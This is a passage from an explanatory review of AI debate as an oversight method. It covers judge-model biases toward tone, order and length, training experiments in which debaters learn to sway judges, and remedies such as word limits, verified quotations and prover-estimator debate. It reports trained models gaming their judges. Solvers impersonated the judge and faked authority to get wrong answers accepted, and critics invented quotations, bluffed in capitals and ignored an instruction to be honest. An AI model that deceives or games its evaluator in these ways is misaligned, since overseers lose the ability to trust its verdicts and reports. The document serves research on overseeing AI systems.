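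If the judge becomes stricter, this should matter less in debate, where the judge compares two sides and would be stricter with both. It could matter more in consultancy, where the judge accepts or rejects a single case. Consistent with this, tone hardly affected how well the judges ranked passages, though it reordered some of them. The rude instructions also discouraged explanations, so rudeness may not have caused every change. Developers comparing debate with consultancy should still give the judge equally polite instructions in both.

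### Whether more capable judges are harder to sway

More capable judges resist some irrelevant influences better, but they don't improve equally across every kind of style. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive versions of MiniMax M2, all modest models by the standards of December 2026. They asked each judge to choose between two answers, then swapped the answers or padded one with extra words.

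On a difficult set of 419 pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. A measure of bias related to padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. More accurate judges were less sensitive to order, with a correlation of −0.96 across the eight models. But even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts, so developers can't assume a strong judge is unbiased. Yang and colleagues did not test confidence, emotion or hostility.

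Lukassen and colleagues did include emotional tone, and their results suggest that its effect is harder to eliminate than that of answer order. When they swapped two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 verdicts per 100 and GPT-4o changed 21, beyond those that changed by chance. No ordinary language model from 2026 changed more than 6. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded padding, while the 2026 models penalised it. Judges did not become less sensitive to emotional tone over the same period.

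The legal study gives another reason to expect improvement, but only in certain models. When shown a one-sided argument and no record of their first decision, the largest proprietary models changed their decisions in 7% to 19% of trials, while the large open models did so in 74% to 93%. Developers can't assume that one large model will resist persuasion because another does.

AI debate deliberately uses a judge that is weaker than the debaters. A developer may upgrade the judge, but the debaters will improve too. Results from old, small judges therefore still have some relevance, though most of the debaters in those experiments were equally old and small. People can also word text specifically to win over a model grader, so a judge that withstands ordinary changes of tone may still fail against a debater trained to exploit it.

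Adding more model judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured this with an error correlation, which is 0 when judges make mistakes independently and 1 when they always make them together. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the majority is right only 71% of the time, according to the paper's formula.

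That correlation is realistic. When the same model judged repeatedly, its errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models. The smallest Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with a single verdict and 48.2% with a majority of five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

The same wording can sway different kinds of judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of decision models and ordinary language models, with a correlation of 0.95. A mixed panel may therefore not protect against a debater who finds wording that sways one member. Before relying on a panel, a developer would need to test its members on the same debates in different tones and check whether their verdicts change together.

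## Whether debaters trained to win become forceful

Training debaters to win can make them forceful. In the most complete experiment so far, critics trained to win began using bold type, capitals and bluffing, especially when the judge was weak. Yet the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer than in training without an opponent, and nobody has shown that the forceful language itself won debates.

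### How training turns a small bias into a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that earned an above-average reward more likely in future. Suppose a debater is forceful in 5% of its speeches, and forceful speeches win 8.6 points more often, the average shift that Liu and colleagues measured in people. In a simple model of training,

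odds of being forceful after n steps = starting odds × e^(0.086n)

so each step multiplies the odds by about 1.09. The debater would be forceful half of the time after 34 steps and 95% of the time after 68. If the advantage were half as large, this would take twice as long, but the debater would end up just as forceful. A small bias delays the habit without weakening it, unless something else in training pushes back.

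An opponent might keep a debater from becoming forceful. In the self-play experiment that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, the critic received a reward of 1 − r when the solver received r. If emphasis wins votes for the critic, the solver can recover them by showing that the emphatic claim is false, or by being emphatic too. But once both are emphatic, either one would lose votes by toning down its language.

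Persuasive tricks also carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for right answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The difference was smaller for models rewarded for convincing a judge. They think this may be because a judge's weaknesses are much the same whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

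### Accuracy with and without a critic

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both sides in debates over competition mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the solver faced the judge without a critic. In the other, a program rewarded the solver for matching the known answer, which shows roughly what the model could achieve with a perfect reward. In debate and in the training without a critic, they used the known answers only to measure progress.

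| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checking | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and a perfect reward:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

That percentage is a ratio of two small differences, and the answer-checking figure comes from a single training run. Debate would have closed 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than the other method that used a judge. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

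After the peak, the solver's reward kept rising without a critic while its accuracy fell, whereas with a critic its accuracy levelled off and stayed high. That stability matters more than the two-point lead the solver briefly had without a critic, because a developer who has no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

To see whether the judge was being fooled, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

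MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are correct.

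| State of the judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 0.69 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the solver | 98% | 80% | 0.93 | 75% | 0.32 |
| Fooled by the critic | 50% | 5% | 0.37 | 64% | 0.43 |

When the solver fools the judge, its reward reaches a new high while the MCC falls by more than half. The judge's 75% accuracy still seems respectable, but it would score 70% by accepting every solution. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. Someone looking only at rewards could mistake this change for healthy strictness.

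In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and remained stable much longer with one. This stability is the most important result because the solver learns from the difference between how the judge treats right and wrong solutions. When right solutions win clearly more votes, the solver is rewarded for solving the problem. As that difference shrinks, the solver has less to learn except how to persuade. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's stability also explains debate's higher peak, but they have not established the mechanism.

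### How the solver and critic learned to argue

Some of the boldest rhetoric came from solvers that had no opponent. They adopted authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed and inserted comments written as if by the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, this impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

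In one published example, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Letter 8 of nine has been typed by lunch, and the solver must find how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. The right answer is 704, since letter 9 might arrive later or already be typed. The solver padded its solution with imagined praise from the judge, the claim that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic) and the words "Easy win", and the judge accepted it.

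Solvers trained against a critic did not develop these tricks, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critics caused more trouble in preliminary runs without a word limit, where they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues add in a blog post that the solver's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracting points for going over stopped the collapse.

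Within these limits, the critic mostly either pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, or quibbled over the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the votes. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. After training, a critic instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions was as adversarial as one instructed to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution.

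At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe critics demanding that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

Two of the published critiques show that a critic can express such certainty whether it is right or wrong. In one, the critic correctly objected that a solver had found a minimum by using a value the variables could never reach. In the other, it attacked a correct solution to a problem about logarithms. Both times the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from its instructions. The judge upheld the first objection and, after working through the algebra, dismissed the second. If a critic claims a decisive error whether or not there is one, the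 claim itself is not evidence of an error, and a judge can ignore it.

### What happened with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself and had to rely on the debaters.

The critic now relied mainly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and it put its claims in bold and capitals. Almost all of its valid criticisms were of copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its MCC held up much less well than the standard judge's had.

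Adding a third turn, in which the solver replied to the critique, made the debate less civil but improved the judging. Solvers answered with bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details. Its MCC was more stable than with two turns, which had already been an improvement on having no critic. The solver's accuracy nearly matched what two-turn debate had achieved with the standard judge. Preliminary runs showed no benefit from the extra turn for the standard judge, whose performance was already steady.

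One exchange from this version suggests why a rude reply might help. The solver had correctly solved a pair of equations, and the critic urged the judge to examine a derivative but named no error. The solver replied that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and that the criticism was "baseless", but it also restated the derivative and explained why it was correct. The judge ruled for the solver. Because the accusation and the explanation came in the same short speech, either could have influenced the verdict.

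Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals between untrained debaters neither improved nor worsened verdicts, and that most of the gain came from the critic's opening position. Rebuttals may help more after training, because a critic that has learned to bluff gives the solver more to correct.

### Whether the emphasis itself won votes

Training can produce capitals and accusations even if the judge doesn't reward them, because it also reinforces whatever happens to accompany a winning move. Suppose honest critiques win 40% of the time and critiques with invented quotations win 60%, whether or not they are written in capitals. If the critic tends to write its inventions in capitals, training will make both more common, even though the capitals don't affect the judge's decision.

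Kenton and colleagues did not separate the effect of the debaters' manner from that of their content. They describe the debaters' manner based on a partly automated reading of transcripts, and they do not report how often emphatic critiques won compared with plain ones. The debaters could also change content, tone and length together. The evidence is clearest for length, since the runs without a word limit failed and those with one did not. Even so, a longer critique could contain more false objections as well as more padding.

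To test this directly, an experimenter could remove the bold type, capitals and accusations from the trained critic's speeches, leave every claim in place and have the judge vote again. If the verdicts stayed the same, the emphasis would be a harmless by-product of bluffing, but if the critic lost votes, the emphasis itself would have been helping it win. The experimenter should also add the same emphasis to plain critiques, both sound and unsound, because removing it only from speeches shaped by training might miss an effect elsewhere.

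Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language, but critics evidently still won by length or bluffing. In a further experiment, they froze the solver and trained a critic with the help of known answers. The critic learned well when its task was to say whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were too erratic or too hard to change. This suggests that honest persuasion is hard to learn. A debater that struggles to persuade the judge with the truth has a reason to try other ways of doing so.

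### What other training experiments found

The debater in the earliest of these successes showed little sign of becoming forceful. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama 3 model in 2024 to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo already trained on human verdicts, partly so that it would not simply agree with whoever was speaking. The debater's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate.

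The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants trained on the same judge quoted about 70% less, although that drop was barely significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The debaters' skill also carried over to another judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Their win rates with it correlated at 0.98 with their win rates in training, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

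Replies again added little, since the judge did just as well after single-turn debates. In a sample debate between two fully trained copies, each began its second speech by saying the other's argument rested on a misinterpretation. Because both made the same charge while defending opposite answers, it didn't help the judge decide which was correct. The experiment did not measure tone. Its debaters could also win with quotations the judge could trust, which critics of a mathematical solution cannot do.

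Wells and colleagues (2026) came closer to the conditions at Google DeepMind. They trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, as Kenton and colleagues note in comparing the two projects, but the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were right. This led the judge to reject more and more correct solutions. In a version where the critic had the last word, it would first agree with the solution, then denounce it when the solver could no longer reply.

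A solver can improve even under such a judge. If the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most right solutions, but solving the problem still triples the chance of a reward. The solver's accuracy can therefore rise while judging gets worse, at least until the critic's attacks erase the difference between those acceptance rates. Kenton and colleagues think their own results differ partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could already mostly solve, and had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning.

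Debaters may not need forceful language to fool a judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics without an opponent, using 12 pairings of solver and fixed judge. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller solver's answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers were fluent, confident solutions with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, written in the same tone as a correct solution.

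Wang's main question was what determines how fast and how far a solver fools its judge. Two possibilities are the gap in ability between them and the quality of the judge itself. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge that was further ahead of its solver was fooled sooner, by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5 in the clearer case, depending on the threshold.

Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. But judges of about the same size differed greatly. Of three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best ended up accepting roughly 37% of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected, and the worst 85%. With so few pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, so the results provide little evidence about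 the large gaps in ability for which debate is intended. None of the judges could reason before answering.

### How each view accounts for the results

There is some evidence that an opponent keeps style in check. Adding a critic removed the impersonation and false authority that solvers had developed alone, and kept the judge's verdicts informative. The critic had to learn alongside the solver, since a fixed critic did no better than none in preliminary runs. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, so a critic that lies can still be useful, provided the solver ends up honest and correct.

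A weak point in this defence is that the solver and critic share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so habits learned in one role might appear in the other. The critic's manner was not visible in the solver's opening answers, but the solver's rebuttals became accusatory. Nobody tested whether the trained model was more aggressive in ordinary conversation.

The critics are better evidence for the view that judges reward manner over truth. Without a limit on length, the critic's best strategy was to overwhelm the judge, and Kenton and colleagues think a hacked judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. Training also overrode an explicit instruction to be honest. If the strongest form of this view were right, solvers would get worse as critics learned to manipulate, but under the word limits they did not. In one test with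 the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, yet the solver improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

The results best fit the view that the outcome depends on the judge and the rules. The same model, trained for the same kind of reward, made mostly mathematical objections before one judge and bluffed in capital letters before a weaker one. Accuracy collapsed without a word limit and stayed stable with one, and a third turn helped only the weaker judge. But this view is also the easiest to fit to any result after the fact. Kenton and colleagues could see that a limit was needed, and that 150 words was short enough, because they had the answers to the mathematics problems. On questions without an answer key, a developer would see the critic winning almost every debate but could not tell from that alone whether the critic was right.

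## Debate rules and judging procedures that limit the effect of style

A developer can make style less useful to debaters, remove it before the judge reads the debate, or change how the judge decides. Researchers have used several of these measures in AI debate, but have rarely run the same debates with and without them.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Verified quotations | Used in debates |
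| Penalties for personal attack | Proposed only |
| Scored confidence | Tested in cooperative discussion without a judge |
| Neutral rewriting | Related tests on single answers, none in debate |
| Statistical style correction | Used to compare chatbots, not in debate |
| Instructions to ignore style | Used in debates, effect not measured |
| Step-by-step reasoning and scoring sheets | Tested on pairs of answers |
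| A judge who checks the critic's claims | Observed in debates |
| Judging in both orders | Used in debates |
| Splitting a dispute into small claims | Proved to work in theory, under assumptions |

Word limits have stronger support, since debate training collapsed without them.

### Rules for debaters

When a program checks quotations against the source and marks those that match, debaters gain less by inventing passages. Khan and colleagues' main results all come from debates with this check, so they don't show how much it contributed. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, some critics made up quotations from the solution they were attacking, which the same check would have caught.

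Quotation checks require a source text, and they confirm only that the quoted words appear in it. A debater can still quote a character who is lying, or stop just before the sentence that retracts the claim. If judges treat a "verified" mark on a quotation as proof of the debater's whole point, the mark will make misleading quotations more persuasive.

Nobody appears to have tested penalties for personal attack in AI debate. A program could read each speech and subtract points for attacks on the opponent. The penalty deters an insult if

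chance of detection × size of penalty > gain in the chance of winning

If an insult raises a debater's chance of winning by five percentage points and the program catches half of all insults, the penalty has to exceed 10% of the reward for a win. Developers don't know the real gain, so they would have to raise the penalty until the insults stopped.

Deciding what counts as an attack is harder. "My opponent invented this quotation" accuses someone of dishonesty, but if it is true, the judge needs to hear it. A heavy penalty for attacks would make honest debaters reluctant to expose dishonesty. A narrower rule would permit only accusations that the judge or a program can check, and would penalise the accuser if the check does not support the accusation. A debater could then say that a quotation is false, but not that its opponent is arguing in bad faith.

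Overconfidence can also be made costly. Suppose each debater states a probability w that its answer is right, and later receives a score:

score = ln w if the answer is right, or ln(1 − w) if it is wrong

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a debater whose answer has a 60% chance of being right scores −0.67 on average if it says 60% and −0.98 if it says 90%, a difference of 0.31. Suppose the exaggeration raised its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, the average shift Liu and colleagues found for other manipulations. If a win is worth 1 point, the developer would have to multiply the score by at least 0.28 to remove the advantage of exaggerating.

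In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models with a score of this kind. Five copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and confidence ratings, and revised their own over five rounds before a majority vote. Because the training also rewarded correct answers, the fairest comparison is with models trained to choose the best answer without the confidence score. Both groups started from equally varied answers. The models trained with the confidence score were more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, typically by about one percentage point.

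Those copies all had the same goal and no judge to persuade. In a debate, the reward for winning conflicts with the score, especially when the experimenter assigns the answers, because a debater that has to defend "no" and honestly gives it a 5% chance of being right has practically conceded.

The score also requires an answer key. If the developer used the judge's verdict instead, a debater whose bluff convinced the judge would score as if it had been calibrated. Developers could mix in questions with known answers and score only those, but this would work only while debaters couldn't tell those questions from the rest.

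Debaters also start out overconfident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten models to privately estimate their chances of winning across 60 debates. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones, although the two sides' chances can average at most 50%. In a separate test, models asked to consider why their opponent might win still began at 67%, but their estimates rose by only three percentage points.

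### Rewriting both sides in one voice

A developer could have another model rewrite both debaters' speeches in the same plain style and show the judge only the new versions. This should remove insults, capitals and differences in fluency. Nobody seems to have tested this in AI debate, but researchers have restyled single answers for model judges.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied judges that favour their own answers. Rewriting the answers in a style meant to be attractive cut one small Llama model's self-preference score from 18.7% to 7.2%. A humorous style cut a small Qwen model's score from 8.4% to 5.9%. Part of the favouritism seems to depend on wording, but neither style was neutral and some self-preference remained.

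*Know Thy Judge* (2025) restyled chatbot answers and gave them to safety judges, which are models that decide whether an answer is harmful. A human annotator almost always kept the original label, but the models' error rates changed. A storytelling style led some judges to mislabel more of the harmful answers as safe. Bullet points improved the judges' accuracy slightly, and a formal news style had mixed effects. A plain voice may therefore also affect a judge. Using it for both sides should cancel some of that effect, because a judge who becomes more lenient will be more lenient with both.

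Rewriting can also erase doubt the judge needs to know about. Suppose debater A writes that a shark's tumour was "probably malignant" because the laboratory report is incomplete. A model told to remove hedges might write "the tumour was malignant". The judge loses an honest estimate, and A now has to defend a claim it never made. But if the model keeps every expression of certainty, it will also preserve a bluffer's "there is no doubt whatever". A possible compromise is to replace such phrases with a stated probability for each claim. Unless the debaters are scored on calibration, though, both could write 99% without penalty.

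A helpful rewriting model might even improve a bad argument by filling in a step that debater B skipped, which would give B credit for reasoning it never gave. Each debater could check its rewritten speech, and a second model could compare the claims in the two versions, but both checks add work and give the debaters something else to argue about. Rewriting sentence by sentence also doesn't change which facts a debater presents or in what order, so a debater could still keep returning to one clue, as in Liu and colleagues' anchoring condition.

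### Subtracting the effect of style

Another approach leaves the speeches alone and corrects the verdicts. Developers already do this when they compare chatbots. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, mentions length-controlled win rates, a correction from 2024 for judges' preference for longer answers. For debate, the developer could fit

logit P(A wins) = a + cQ + bX

where Q is the quality of A's case minus that of B's, and bX is the style term from Liu and colleagues' model. The developer then drops bX and recalculates the probability.

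Suppose a = 0, c = 1 and b = 0.35. Debater B has slightly better evidence, so Q = −0.2, but debater A is forceful. The fitted log-odds that A wins are −0.2 + 0.35 = 0.15, or a 54% chance. Without the style term, they are −0.2, or a 45% chance. If each debater's reward is its estimated chance of winning, removing the style term lowers A's reward from 0.54 to 0.45.

Everything depends on measuring quality separately, and developers turn to debate precisely because they find that hard. Suppose they leave quality out and fit only style. Judges in this example don't care about force at all, but being right adds 0.8 to a side's log-odds, and the forceful side is right in 80% of debates because debaters with good evidence write more firmly. The forceful side then wins

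0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 31% = 61.4%

of debates. The model attributes this to style and estimates b at 0.46. Subtracting that figure penalises firm debaters who are right and helps firm debaters' opponents, who are usually wrong. The right side's average chance of winning falls from 69% to 62%, so the correction has created a bias where there was none.

Adding a good measure of argument quality to the statistical model would help, as long as enough debates pair a forceful style with the wrong answer. Otherwise the model can't separate the effect of force from the effect of quality, as with Agarwal and Khanna's data. An experiment that varies force and correctness independently avoids this problem. But training debaters on rewards corrected for style could push them toward another style that the formula doesn't measure, so the developer would need to repeat the experiment as the debaters change.

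### Instructions, scoring sheets and warnings

Telling a judge to ignore style takes almost no effort, and researchers have done so for years. Prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) told model judges not to let length influence them. A prompt in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also told them not to favour an answer because of its position or the assistant's name. These instructions may help somewhat, but Kenton and colleagues' judge still favoured long critiques after being told to ignore persuasive language.

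Prasad and Nguyen gave their model judges much more detailed instructions. They told the judges to disregard "rhetorical flourishes", quote both sides on every major disagreement, justify each decision in at least two sentences and comment on every speech. Even with these instructions, the judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7%, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced motions. They didn't run the same debates without the instructions, so the effect of the instructions is unknown.

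The evidence is better for making a model reason step by step before it decides. Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

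Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models improved, but they still had a strong preference for formatting.

Scoring sheets did less to limit the effect of style. Soumik asked judges to rate accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before choosing an answer. On 400 ordinary comparisons, this changed their agreement with human preferences by no more than about two percentage points. On 200 harder pairs, in which the worse answer had some superficial appeal, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.5%. Rating clarity may lead judges to reward polish, so a debate checklist should probably cover particular facts and inferences instead.

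A judge can also improve overall without becoming less sensitive to style. When Soumik combined reasoning, a scoring sheet and judging in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people on 69.5% of the ordinary comparisons, up from 58.0%, but its bias towards formatting also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73.

Legal scholars have proposed checklists and written reasons for trial judges too. A judge who goes through each relevant factor, or explains a ruling before announcing it, can reconsider a first impression. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviewed research on real judges and concluded that they rely heavily on intuition. That supports the case for a remedy but doesn't show that checklists are the right one, because a judge can decide by intuition and then fill in the form to match.

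Warnings may simply make a judge harder to convince. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who correctly identified the manipulated side were no more accurate than the rest. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a model judge that was prompted to be sceptical. The judge rejected many more right answers but did not accept correspondingly fewer wrong ones. A warning should therefore tell the judge what to check, such as whether a quotation appears in the source, rather than just to be suspicious.

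### Judges who check the critic's claims

Elasky and colleagues studied how a judge responds to criticism of a solution. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers a program could check. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

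They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For each kind of solution,

F1 = 2 × correct identifications / (2 × correct identifications + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two values. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

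Debate clearly helped for three of the five model pairs. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of just summarising what it had read.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
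| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Adding a critic to those pairs did not improve the judge's verdicts.

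In one example of a useful criticism, the task was to write a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram, with n points and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program rejected a requested total only if it was below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through a case with three points and a requested total of 3, which is below the minimum of 5, and rejected the program.

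In another debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. A checklist wouldn't have prevented this, because the judge had already produced something that looked like one. A developer could require the judge to run the program on the disputed input, or have another program do it.

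Debate helped mostly by catching mistakes. In the successful pairs, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions with debate, and rejected about the same share of right ones. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant did not help as much as adding a critic, so the gain didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy. Five pairs are also too few to tell whether debate needs a better critic, a judge that checks, or just more capable models, since these tended to occur together. The successful judges scored within three points of their critics' own macro-F1. They could have done that by copying a good critic, so the evidence that they did more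 than copy comes from the transcripts.

Elasky and colleagues did not vary tone, and their critics had not been trained with a reward for winning and were free to agree with the proposer. A critic trained to condemn every solution would fail their first condition, because a judge could learn nothing from its stance about whether the solution was right. The judge could still benefit from an objection it could check, however harshly worded.

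One recommendation is to test, before using debate on a new kind of question, whether the critic outperforms the unaided judge on a sample with known answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The developer could also test for the effect of style by presenting the same objections both calmly and harshly.

### Speaking order and mixed panels

Judging every debate in both orders evens out any fixed advantage of speaking first, but it requires twice as many judgments. This is easy when debaters write simultaneously, but if the second speaker replies to the first, the developer has to generate a new debate for each order.

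The method of combining the two verdicts also affects accuracy. Soumik recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed after the answers swapped places. On the 200 harder pairs, this turned some correct verdicts into ties, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%. Averaging probabilities would keep more information. If a judge gives A an 80% chance when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, A gets the average, 60%, instead of a tie.

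A panel with varied members may still favor one side. Prasad and Nguyen's panel had two copies each of three models, and the side opposing the motion won most of the debates. That side may have argued better, but Prasad and Nguyen couldn't tell without known answers.

### Breaking a dispute into small claims

A judge has less need to rely on tone if the dispute narrows to a fact it can look up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic says one function returns the wrong value, and the programmer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes a single step, which depends on a software library, and the two end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

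A dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces that are too hard to check. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can find out with a quick test that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but not which. If he has to pick a false claim, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

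In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way, until the judge can settle what is left. In the last round,

Alice's reward = direction × (judge's answer − Bob's probability)

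where the direction is 1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high", and the judge's answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign. Earlier rounds use similar but smaller rewards, based on whether Bob's estimates are consistent from one round to the next.

Suppose only one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each of her claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one claim and says his probability is "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average, she gains nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find, and expressing more certainty doesn't change her reward.

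Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator with about as much computation as a dishonest prover can win on average, even when the argument is too complicated to follow. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies before the majority disappeared. A proof with ten essential steps is more fragile, because a 5% doubt about each step could add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion. The rules can therefore reject a correct argument if the prover can't find a more robust way to make it.

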